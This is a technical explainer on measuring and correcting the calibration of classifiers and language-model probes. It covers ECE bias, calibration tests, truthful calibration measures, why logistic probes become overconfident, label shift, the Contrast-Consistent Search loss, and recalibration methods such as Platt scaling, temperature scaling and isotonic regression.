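A common rule of thumb is that a classifier with an ECE below 0.05 is well calibrated. With 100 evenly spread cases and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would fail this test nearly every time. With 10,000 cases, a classifier with an ECE of 0.04 would pass, even though it is almost certainly miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated one would score only a quarter of that by chance. The rule also doesn't account for how the probabilities are used. If p is 0.001 for a large group of requests and 4% of them are harmful, the gap is only 0.039, but anyone who relies on p will expect one harmful request per thousand when there are forty.

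The level of noise depends on the scores as well as the sample size. A calibrated classifier that gives 50 cases p = 0.01 and 50 cases p = 0.99 has an average ECE of only about 0.01, a tenth of the figure for evenly spread scores. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that ECE can overestimate the error by different amounts for different models, so comparing two models on the same test set doesn't remove the problem. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the overestimate grows as the true error shrinks, so ECE is least accurate for the best-calibrated classifiers. Averaging the ECEs of many small batches doesn't correct the overestimate, since each one is too high.

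### Better estimates and better diagrams

**Equal-count bins** have edges chosen so that every bin holds the same number of cases. Many classifiers put most of their scores near 0 and 1, which leaves the middle bins almost empty if all bins have the same width. Equal-count bins avoid estimating a calibration gap from two or three labels, but some of them become very wide. If 95% of cases score below 0.1, the top bin of ten will run from somewhere below 0.1 to 1, and large errors in opposite directions can cancel inside it.

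**Debiased estimates.** Another option is to estimate the contribution of chance and subtract it. For squared gaps, the amount to subtract is ȳ(1−ȳ)/(m−1), where ȳ is the share of positives in the bin. In the top bin of the example, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0055, so more than half of the squared gap could be noise. Over all four bins, the correction lowers the root-mean-square gap from 0.11 to 0.07. For ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* offers only an approximation, which *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes. The method treats each bin's share of positives as a normal distribution around the observed value, draws from it repeatedly to estimate how much the noise inflates ECE, and subtracts that amount. The 2022 paper also replaces the random draws with an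 integral, which is faster.

A kernel estimator avoids the hard edges of bins, which can separate scores of 0.499 and 0.501 while grouping 0.501 with 0.599. At each score, it takes a weighted average of the labels, with more weight on cases whose scores are close. The Python library `reliably` computes a smoothed ECE this way, using a bell curve for the weights. Choosing the width of the curve involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of bins. In the simulations of *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, a kernel estimator had the lowest bias of seven methods when calibration was perfect, but a very high bias under realistic conditions. Debiased ECE with equal-count bins came second in the perfect case and is probably the safer choice.

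Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend replacing the bins in a reliability diagram with a fixed rule, such as isotonic regression, which sorts the cases by p and finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the labels in squared error. Wherever the share of positives falls as p rises, it pools neighbouring cases until the share no longer falls, so the data determine the groups. In the example with scores of 0.82 and 0.98, the shares of harmful requests were 0.92 and 0.88. Isotonic regression pools these cases and assigns 0.90 to both scores, revealing a gap of 0.08 at each score that the single bin hid.

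The average squared difference between p and this curve estimates the miscalibration part of the Brier score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fit the curve on one set of cases and evaluate on another, because a curve fitted to the same labels would also fit the noise in those labels.

### Tests of calibration

A debiased estimate can still be above zero by chance. A significance test estimates how often a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an error at least as large. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) catalogues 82 ways to measure calibration and describes consistency resampling, a method that works for nearly all of them. To test for perfect calibration, the method draws a new set of scores from the observed ones, gives each a random label that is positive with probability equal to its score, and computes the ECE. After a few thousand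 repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated ECEs that are at least as large as the observed one.

If a perfectly calibrated classifier gave the same scores to the 100 requests in the table, its ECE would average about 0.06 and would be 0.10 or more about 6% of the time. The observed ECE of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, even though it is twice the usual limit.

A calibration test doesn't show whether the error is large enough to matter. Lane points out that with enough data a test will reject any real classifier, since none is perfectly calibrated. *T-Cal* (2022) applied both a test and a debiased squared ECE to image classifiers and found no clear relation between the size of the estimate and whether the classifier passed.

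Most tests also treat all gaps alike, while for many uses the costly errors are the confident ones. Martin-Maroto and colleagues proposed the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) in May 2026 to detect these. It adds up 1/(1−c) over the wrong predictions only and divides by the number of all predictions:

CSR = (1/N) × Σ 1/(1−c), summed over the errors

CSR counts each error made with confidence c as 1/(1−c) and averages over all predictions. A calibrated classifier gets a share 1−c of its predictions at confidence c wrong, so its average is 1 at every level of confidence. A CSR of 10 means that errors this confident would be normal for a calibrated classifier on a dataset ten times as large. In the example, the classifier made 12 errors at c = 0.9, which count 10 each, and 13 at c = 0.6, which count 2.5 each, so CSR is (120 + 32.5)/100, or about 1.5.

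Under perfect calibration, the standard deviation of CSR is approximately √(Σ c/(1−c)) / N, summed over all predictions. Here that is 0.26, so the result is two standard deviations above 1, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the 6% from ECE, because CSR specifically measures overconfidence and this classifier is overconfident. But the normal approximation is rough for a sample this small. In simulations with 100 perfectly calibrated predictions, Martin-Maroto and colleagues found CSR more than three standard deviations above 1 in 0.7% of runs, instead of the expected 0.13%.

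They also prove that ECE can be below 1/N while CSR is as high as you like. A single wrong prediction at c = 0.999999 among 1,000 predictions adds at most 0.001 to ECE but 1,000 to CSR. That sensitivity is useful if the labels are right, but if someone mislabelled that one case, CSR is worthless. CSR is also undefined when c is exactly 1, and a CSR near 1 doesn't guarantee calibration, since overconfidence at one level can offset underconfidence at another. CSR is best used alongside a reliability diagram.

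### Measures that reward honest probabilities

Because of chance, a classifier can also lower its ECE by becoming less informative. On 100 evenly spread cases, the perfectly calibrated classifier above has an average ECE of 0.10, which fails the 0.05 rule. If we replace every score with the base rate of 0.5, all the cases land in one bin, where noise averages out, and the average ECE falls to 0.04. That passes the rule, even though the scores no longer distinguish between cases.

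A developer who picks the layer for a probe by its ECE will tend to favour layers whose scores bunch together, even without meaning to game the measure. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. They showed that no previously known calibration measure met this condition exactly, and they constructed the first one that does.

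Their method adds up p − y, the score minus the true label, over the cases in each bin and squares the total. If the scores are the true probabilities and the cases are independent, the expected result for each bin is the sum of p(1−p) over its cases. Summed over all bins, this is the same however the bins are drawn. A forecaster who reports true probabilities therefore can't lower the expected result by moving cases between bins, and a forecaster whose expected bin totals aren't zero incurs an added penalty. The usual squared ECE lacks this property because it divides each squared total by the size of the bin, so noise adds less per case in large bins.

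Hartline and colleagues turn this into a measure that needs no choice of bins. They cut the scale at a random point, square the total on each side, add the two squares, divide by N², and average over all possible cuts. A simpler option is squared ECE with equal-count bins and ties broken at random. This measure is truthful because every bin is the same size, so dividing by size makes no difference.

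Lu and colleagues extended the result to several classes. They found that the confidence version of ECE needs an extra correction, because a forecaster can also change which class gets the highest probability. Their truthful measures ranked the image classifiers in much the same order with 5 bins as with 2,000, whereas ordinary ECE had reversed the order.

The guarantee requires the forecaster to make all the predictions before seeing any outcomes, as a classifier does on a fixed test set. A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next prediction has more opportunity to cheat. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) describe a sequence that starts with fair coin flips, followed by outcomes certain to be 0 and then outcomes certain to be 1. An honest forecaster predicts 0.5, then 0, then 1, and has some error from the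 coin flips. A dishonest one keeps predicting 0.5 on just enough of the certain outcomes to even out the 0s and 1s, and gets an ECE of exactly zero. Gokul and colleagues prove that in this setting no measure can be perfectly truthful and still reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts, but they construct measures that come extremely close.

### What a study should report

An ECE reported alone is nearly impossible to interpret. Readers need to know the number of labelled cases, the number and type of bins, and whether the study compared p with the share of positives or confidence with accuracy. With these and the distribution of scores, they can work out how much of the ECE chance alone would produce, though it is better if the study reports this.

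Estimates of calibration error also need a confidence interval. The usual way to get one is bootstrapping, which resamples the cases with replacement. Each resample adds noise to the noise already in the data, so for ordinary ECE the interval tends to be too high. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for the squared version. Intervals for the individual bins are easier to compute and often more useful, because they show where on the confidence scale the mismatch is.

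Finally, a study should report a proper score, such as the Brier score or log loss, which doesn't reward a classifier for just predicting the base rate. Because proper scores also reward discrimination, they can't show which of two different classifiers is better calibrated. They work well for comparing a classifier with a corrected version of itself, since any improvement in the expected score must then come from better calibration. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) used the change in proper scores to compare correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, arguing that no estimator of calibration error is widely accepted.

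On 100 labelled requests, the invented safety classifier had an ECE of 0.10, computed by comparing p with the share of harmful requests in each of four equal-width bins. A perfectly calibrated classifier would average 0.06 on samples of this size. Where p was 0.9, 80% of requests were harmful, with a 95% interval from 61% to 92%. The Brier score was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for predicting the base rate for every request.

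## Why classifiers and probes report probabilities that are too extreme

Most classifiers and probes learn by minimizing log loss. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper score, so on average it is lowest when the probabilities are right. If 70% of cases are positive, an output of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for an output of 0.7.

The argument that training should produce calibrated classifiers applies to the average log loss over a whole population, but training minimizes the loss on a sample. The sample may be small, and the cases in deployment may come from a different population. Some probes aren't trained with log loss.

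### Balance on the training data

In one respect, logistic regression delivers exactly what the argument promises. Written in terms of the logit z and the true label y, the loss on one case is log(1 + e^z) − yz, and its slope with respect to z is σ(z) − y, which is p − y. Raising the bias b by a small amount raises every logit by the same amount, so the slope of the total loss with respect to b is the sum of p − y over all the training cases. At the minimum this slope is zero, which means

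Σp = Σy

If 240 of 800 training cases are positive, the classifier's predicted probabilities for those 800 cases add up to exactly 240. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this unless the software also penalizes the intercept b, in which case the sum is only approximately 240.

Without a penalty, each weight gives a similar equation, Σ(p − y)xⱼ = 0, where xⱼ is the feature that the weight multiplies. In the spam filter, the address-book feature is 1 for known senders and 0 for strangers, so the average p equals the average y within each group. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding the results gives Σ(p − y)z = 0, where z is the logit. When this holds, scaling all the logits up or down by a common factor cannot reduce the training loss. An unpenalized logistic regression is therefore neither overconfident nor underconfident overall on its training data.

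These equations constrain single predictions only weakly, because errors in opposite directions cancel in a sum. They also don't hold for new cases, because training chose the weights to satisfy them for one particular set of labels, including any chance variation in those labels. A classifier that has memorized its training labels outputs 1 for every positive case and 0 for every negative one. It is perfectly balanced and even perfectly calibrated on the training data, but that is no reason to trust its outputs on new cases.

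### Fewer examples than dimensions

A probe can easily memorize its training labels if the number of training examples, n, is smaller than the number of entries in each hidden state, d. Giving every positive example a logit of 1 and every negative example a logit of −1 means solving n linear equations for d weights. Such a system almost always has a solution, even if the labels are random. The two classes are then linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights puts all the positives on one side of the boundary and all the negatives on the other.

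Once the classes are separable, larger weights always lower the loss:

| Weights multiplied by | Training logits | p for the positive examples | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 5 | ±5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | ±10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so no set of weights is best. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) points out that gradient descent, the usual training method, makes the weights grow without limit in this situation. The classifier becomes close to a step function and outputs almost exactly 0 or 1 even where the true probability is in between.

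Probabilities can be too extreme even when there are somewhat more training examples than dimensions. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated data with noisy labels. In one of its settings, the classes remained separable up to about 2.4 examples per dimension. Below that point, and with almost no penalty on the weights, cases with a predicted probability of 0.75 were positive half the time. This happens because, when the weights are enormous, only a case almost exactly on the boundary gets a score as moderate as 0.75, and a case on the boundary is equally likely to be positive or negative.

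Many probes are in this range. Mishra and colleagues trained theirs on 800 statements, using hidden states with 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used 600 examples per subject area. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used larger training sets, with 1,531 to 7,473 examples, but even 7,473 examples is only 1.8 per dimension for a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions. The figure of 2.4 is only a rough guide, because real hidden states aren't distributed like the features in Clarté and colleagues' simulations.

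Mishra and colleagues penalized large weights, but many of their outputs were still at 0 or 1. For one exam question, a probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 of being correct and the right answer 0.003. This may be because the penalty applies to the weights and not to the logits. If every entry of the hidden states were ten times as large, weights a tenth the size would produce the same logits with a hundredth of the penalty. A penalty setting that works well for features near 1 may therefore have almost no effect for hidden states with large entries.

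More flexible probes can memorize their training data even more easily. *Future Confidence Distillation* found that replacing the linear probe with a small neural network of one or two layers made calibration substantially worse in every subject area, and attributed this to overfitting.

### Overconfidence with plenty of data

It would be natural to conclude that overconfidence goes away once there are many more examples than dimensions. Bai and colleagues proved that it only shrinks. They gave logistic regression every advantage. The features are independent and normally distributed, the true probability of a positive label is exactly σ(w*·x) for some true weights w*, and the classifier has exactly this form. (There is no bias term, because the classes are equally common.) The number of examples n and the number of dimensions d both grow, with d/n approaching a fixed small value. In that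 limit, for every p between 0.5 and 1,

p − (share of positives among cases scored p) ≈ C × d/n

where C depends on p and is always positive. The same holds below 0.5 by symmetry, so the fitted classifier is overconfident at every level of confidence.

To see why, compare the fitted weights ŵ with the true weights w*. Each is an arrow in d-dimensional space, with a length and a direction. Let θ be the angle between them, and take a new case to which the classifier gives the logit z = ŵ·x. What is its true logit, w*·x? Split w* into a part that points along ŵ, with length |w*| cos θ, and a part at right angles to it, with length |w*| sin θ. The fitted logit fixes how far x extends along ŵ, namely z/|ŵ|, but carries no information about x at right angles to ŵ. In that direction x is just a normally distributed random number Z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true logit is therefore

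(|w*| cos θ / |ŵ|) × z + |w*| sin θ × Z

and the share of positives among cases scored p is the average of σ over this expression, with z = log(p/(1−p)).

Errors in ŵ shrink the multiplier on z, because ŵ is too long and points the wrong way, and they also add noise. The noise averages to zero, but averaging over it still pulls the true rate towards 0.5. This is because the sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1, so a positive logit loses more probability when it moves down than it gains when it moves up by the same amount.

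With many dimensions, most of the estimation error in ŵ is perpendicular to w*, because w* is only one direction out of d. Adding a perpendicular error to a vector always makes it longer, by Pythagoras' theorem, so ŵ tends to be too long. In logistic regression, the part of ŵ that points along w* is also slightly too long on average.

Bai and colleagues simulated this with n = 2,000 examples and d = 100 dimensions, which is 20 examples per dimension and more than most probes get. The classifier was overconfident at all levels of confidence. Putting the paper's approximations for small d/n into the formula, with true weights of length 1, gives a sense of the size:

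- The fitted weights have length 1.16, and point about 25° away from the true weights.
- The multiplier on z is 0.78, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.42.
- At p = 0.9, z is 2.2, so the true logit averages 1.7.
- Averaging σ over the noise gives a true rate of about 0.84.

With 10,000 examples instead of 2,000, the same calculation gives a true rate of 0.887. The gap falls from about 0.06 to 0.013, roughly in proportion to d/n. The theoretical curves were almost identical to the average simulated curves, even with only 100 dimensions.

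The assumption of normally distributed features is strong, so Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs of five kinds of objects, each described by 3,072 numbers, and it was again overconfident. They then replaced the labels with random ones drawn from the fitted model, which guaranteed that the model was correct. The overconfidence got worse, so a wrong model can't be the main cause here.

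A wrong model can leave some miscalibration that more data won't remove. Clarté and colleagues generated labels with a curve slightly different from the sigmoid, and the gap at p = 0.75 levelled off at about 0.001 instead of falling to zero. That gap is negligible, but the two curves have nearly the same shape. The true log odds may not be a linear function of a hidden state, and where they aren't, the remaining error could be much larger and could make the probabilities either too extreme or not extreme enough.

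The angle θ between ŵ and w* also limits what a correction can achieve. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) shows that the larger θ is, the further the scores have to move towards chance to be calibrated. At 90°, ŵ contains no information about the labels, so the only calibrated output based on it is the base rate.

### How a penalty can overshoot

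Since the fitted weights are too large, shrinking them should make the probabilities less extreme. Regularization shrinks them by adding a penalty to the loss, usually proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty also guarantees that a best set of weights exists even when the classes are separable.

In the example with 2,000 cases, suppose for simplicity that the penalty shortens ŵ without turning it. The cases that used to get p = 0.9 are positive 84% of the time. If the weights shrink by 25%, these cases get p = 0.84, which is right. If the weights shrink by 50%, they get p = 0.75, which is underconfident. Clarté and colleagues found the same progression from overconfidence to underconfidence as they increased the penalty. With an extreme penalty, the weights vanish and every case gets the base rate, which is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between cases. Averaging the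 outputs of several probes can also cause underconfidence.

Developers usually choose the strength of the penalty by trying several values on held-out data and picking the one with the fewest wrong labels or the lowest log loss. In Clarté and colleagues' setting, the two choices led to nearly the same accuracy, but choosing by log loss made the classifier much less overconfident in most cases. This makes sense because shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes the log loss but not the labels at a cutoff of 0.5. Log loss is a sensible default, although its advantage reversed in some settings with many examples and noisy labels.

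### When the base rate changes

Even a perfectly calibrated probe becomes miscalibrated if positives are rarer in deployment than in training. Developers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as Mishra and colleagues did, but in deployment, one request in a hundred or fewer may be harmful.

If only the base rate changes, the correction follows from Bayes' rule. Write π for the base rate. The odds that a case with features x is positive are

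P(positive | x) / P(negative | x) = [P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)] × [π / (1−π)]

The ratio in the first bracket compares how common the features x are among positives and among negatives. It stays the same if positives still look like positives and negatives still look like negatives. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, call this situation label shift and give the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but its symptoms are the same as before. Only π changes, so

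new odds = old odds × [new π / (1 − new π)] ÷ [old π / (1 − old π)]

If a probe is trained on balanced data, the base rate in training is 0.5, which is odds of 1. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9. If 1% of cases in deployment are positive, the base rate there is odds of 1/99, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1/11. This is a probability of 1/12, or about 0.08.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to 90 of every 5,000 positive cases and 10 of every 5,000 negative ones. Among 10,000 requests in deployment, 100 are positive and 9,900 are negative, so about 1.8 positives and 19.8 negatives will get this score. Positives therefore make up 1.8 of the 21.6 requests that score 0.9, or about 8%.

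| p from a probe calibrated on balanced data | Correct probability if 1% of cases are positive |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

Here, the probe's scores are all too high, rather than too extreme in both directions, so it is overconfident in its positive labels and underconfident in its negative ones.

On the logit scale, the correction subtracts log 99, or about 4.6, from every score. This is equivalent to changing the bias b, so the order of the cases and the AUROC stay the same. A developer who knows both base rates can apply it without any new labels, but it only works if the scores were already calibrated. A saturated probe that outputs 0.999999 will still output 0.9999 after the correction.

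Some methods estimate an unknown new base rate from unlabelled cases, but Popordanoska and colleagues note that one of the standard methods also assumes calibrated predictions. The assumption that positives look the same as before may fail too, for example if real attackers write differently from the people who wrote the training examples.

### When the inputs change

Mishra and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of a change in the inputs. They had a language model rewrite each exam statement in the style of a patient, a clinical note and an informal internet post. The medical content stayed the same, and so did the base rate, since every set contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect statements. They trained the probes on the textbook versions only. For each style, they then looked for the cutoff on p that best separated correct from incorrect statements. These are the results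 for the probe on Llama-3-8B, a language model made by Meta:

| Style | AUROC | Best cutoff on p |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Patient | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Clinical note | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Informal post | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The ranking got worse but was still useful in every style, while the best cutoff moved from one end of the scale to the other. Each cutoff comes from only 200 statements, so the exact values are noisy, but the cutoff moved by a similar amount with all four language models.

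A simple explanation for such swings in a probe's scores is that a change in style adds roughly the same vector v to every hidden state. This shifts every logit by about w·v, where w is the probe's weight vector, so the scores rise or fall together and mostly keep their order. Scaling up w makes the shift larger, so the overly large weights that make a probe overconfident on familiar text also make it more sensitive to changes in style.

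Classifiers and probes can report extreme but wrong probabilities for kinds of input that were rare in their training data. In one case, about a patient with schizophrenia, a probe gave a probability of 0.000 to the correct statement that the drug bromocriptine is "not likely to be the causative agent". Mishra and colleagues suggest that the probe was trained on mostly affirmative statements and so learned to associate the word "not" with wrong answers.

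### Deep networks since 2017

Much of the interest in overconfidence goes back to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues on deep neural networks. In one of its examples, which Bai and colleagues cite, an image classifier had an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72%. Guo and colleagues also found that making networks deeper and wider worsened their overconfidence, even when it improved their accuracy. The usual explanation is the same as for probes trained on too few examples. Once a large network fits all its training labels, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its logits.

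Deep networks are no longer reliably overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older designs on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The recent ones were more accurate but underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. The recent networks were trained with more data and stronger regularization. Regularization that was too strong could explain the underconfidence, but the study didn't isolate the cause.

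Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise altered images, which generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The recent ones had been underconfident, so they often became better calibrated because the two errors partly cancelled. A low calibration error on unfamiliar data can therefore be a coincidence. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent ones.

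Language models can still be badly overconfident. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model that predicts the outcomes of events and gives a probability for each prediction. The model gave about 22% of its answers a probability above 0.9, but only about 72% of those answers were right. It was overconfident at every sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its text is.

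The labels can also be too certain. If 60 out of 100 people think that one sentence follows from another and 40 disagree, a dataset usually records only the majority's answer, and training pushes p towards 1. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared the distribution of human answers with the outputs of classifiers whose logits had already been rescaled to suit the majority labels. The logits had to be divided by a further factor of about 1.3 for images and 2.2 to 3.5 for sentences to match the human answers as closely as possible. Whether such a classifier counts as overconfident depends on whether p is supposed to predict the majority's label or the answer of a randomly chosen person.

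### Training that rewards confidence itself

Log loss rewards confident outputs only if they are usually right, but some training methods reward confidence whether or not it is right. The best-known example for probes is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced to find out, without labels, whether a language model represents a statement as true.

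CCS starts with yes/no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turns each into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". It records the model's hidden state for both. Next it subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is at the end. It then trains a probe of the usual form, σ(w·h + b), to minimize the average over all questions of

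[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The squared difference measures consistency. Exactly one of the two answers is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The probe could meet this requirement by outputting 0.5 for everything. The squared minimum, which Burns and colleagues call the confidence loss, prevents that by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
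|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers to the question but have the same loss. When the two probabilities add up to 1, the smaller one is 1 − c, where c is the probe's confidence, so the total loss is (1 − c)². This falls as confidence rises, whatever the true answer is. If the hidden states don't reveal the answer to a question, log loss would be lowest on average at 0.5, while the CCS loss is equally low at 0 and 1. A CCS probe's high confidence is therefore evidence that the training worked, but not that the answers are right.

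The answers can still be fairly accurate. Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 67% for asking the models directly and 84% for logistic regression trained with labels. But the loss doesn't determine which side of the boundary means "yes", so for these figures Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes beyond a choice between two opposite answers. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, however irrelevant, a probe that outputs 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ in one group, and the reverse in the other, has a loss of exactly zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end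 of prompts containing film reviews, which CCS had classified well as positive or negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and in many runs the probe instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt instead mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

Researchers were still building on this loss in late 2025, for instance in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025). A probe that detects the word "Banana" can be as consistent and confident as one that detects truth. Farquhar and colleagues could tell the two apart only because they had the true labels.

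## Correcting the probabilities with labelled data

Recalibration uses labelled cases to correct the scores without changing the classifier. It fits a function that replaces each score p with a better probability q. The common methods differ mainly in how many parameters they estimate from those cases.

### Four ways to fit the correction

In the example from the section on measurement, the safety classifier gave each of the 100 labelled requests a score of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 or 0.90. The shares of requests at those scores that turned out to be harmful were 0.15, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.80, respectively.

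Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, is a logistic regression with a single feature, the classifier's own logit z:

q = σ(Az + B)

The correction first converts each p back into its logit, which gives −2.20, −0.41, 0.41 and 2.20. It then finds the A and B that minimize the log loss on the 100 labels, which here are A = 0.74 and B = 0.18. A request with p = 0.9 gets the new logit 0.74 × 2.20 + 0.18 = 1.81, so q is 0.86. Because A is below 1, it pulls every logit towards zero, which counters overconfidence. B then moves them all up by 0.18. The corrected probabilities add up to 49, the actual number of harmful requests, while the raw ones add up to 45.

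Temperature scaling fixes B at zero and fits one number, the temperature T:

q = σ(z/T)

In the example, the temperature T is 1.40. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so no label changes at the usual cutoff. But it can't fully correct a classifier whose scores are consistently too low. In the example, the corrected probabilities add up to only 46.

Histogram binning divides the scale into bins and replaces each score with the share of positives among the labelled cases in its bin, so it fits one number per bin instead of a formula. Isotonic regression, which the section on measurement used to draw reliability diagrams, determines the groups from the data and produces a step function that gives q for new cases.

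| Method | Numbers fitted | p = 0.10 | p = 0.40 | p = 0.60 | p = 0.90 | ECE on the same labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Histogram binning, four bins | 4 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Isotonic regression | 3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

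Correction methods that fit more parameters need more labels. In histogram binning, if half the cases in a bin are positive, the observed share of positives has a standard error of 0.16 with ten labels and 0.05 with 100, so ten bins need about 1,000 labels to estimate each probability to within about 0.05. Isotonic regression needs a similar number of labels.

Platt scaling uses all the labels to estimate just two numbers, A and B, but 100 labels still leave both uncertain. In the example, the standard errors are about 0.15 for A and 0.25 for B, so B could be positive or negative. The corrected score of 0.86 has a 95% interval from about 0.71 to 0.94. Four times as many labels would halve the standard errors. The estimates are less certain when positives are rare. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a random sample of 100 requests will include about one harmful request, which is too few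 to fit even two numbers.

With plenty of labels, the flexible methods can be more accurate than Platt scaling, because the true curve may not be a sigmoid. In the example, requests scored 0.60 and 0.90 were harmful equally often. No Platt curve can reproduce that unless A is zero, which gives every request the same probability.

### Why the correction needs fresh labels

Fitting the correction on the classifier's own training data doesn't work. Training an unpenalized logistic regression already finds the scale and shift of the logits that minimize the training loss, so Platt scaling on the same data would return A = 1 and B = 0 and change nothing.

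If a probe has memorized its training labels, the log loss keeps falling as A grows, so the correction would do harm by pushing all the scores even closer to 0 and 1.

Testing the correction requires labels that were not used to fit it. As the last column of the table shows, histogram binning and isotonic regression have an ECE of zero on the labels used to fit them, and this would be true even if those labels were random.

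Developers with few labels can get around part of this by cross-fitting. They split the data into, say, five parts, train the classifier on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every case has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The scikit-learn library automates this.

### What a correction can't repair

A correction can't separate cases that have the same p. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive A don't change the ranking of cases, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did between 0.60 and 0.90, and histogram binning can reverse the order of two bins.

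Mishra and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the probe that had given a wrong answer 1.000 and the right one 0.003. The two scores became 0.795 and 0.249. They are less extreme, but the wrong answer still scores higher, and applying an increasing function to the scores cannot change that.

A correction is also valid only for the population its labels came from. If only the base rate changes, shifting B by a known amount fixes the correction, as the previous section showed. A change in the inputs is harder to fix, because the same p can then correspond to a different true probability. The best cutoff for the Llama-3-8B probe is 0.64 on textbook statements and 0.04 on informal posts, and no single increasing function can map both to 0.5.

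### What the 2025 results prove

Platt scaling had been in wide use for about 25 years when Li and Sur gave the first proof that it works for classifiers with about as many dimensions as training examples. Many probes are classifiers of this kind. Li and Sur also introduced a second method, called angular calibration.

Both build on the geometry in the previous section. Among cases with fitted logit z, the true logit varies around kz with a standard deviation of s, where k and s depend on the angle θ between the fitted and the true weights. Angular calibration estimates θ and averages σ over this variation directly. It estimates θ from the training data, except that it uses a small held-out set to determine whether θ is above or below 90°. In 5,000 simulations with 100 held-out cases, it chose the wrong side of 90° 0.89% of the time.

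Li and Sur prove three things, all for normally distributed features and labels that follow a linear model:

- Angular calibration is calibrated in the limit where the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow in proportion.
- In the same limit, no other function of the logit gets closer to the true probabilities, whether one measures closeness by squared error, log loss or any other member of a large family called Bregman divergences.
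- As the number of held-out labels grows, Platt scaling converges to the same curve.

The second result holds because the best guess from z alone is the average true rate among cases with that z, and calibration requires outputting this average.

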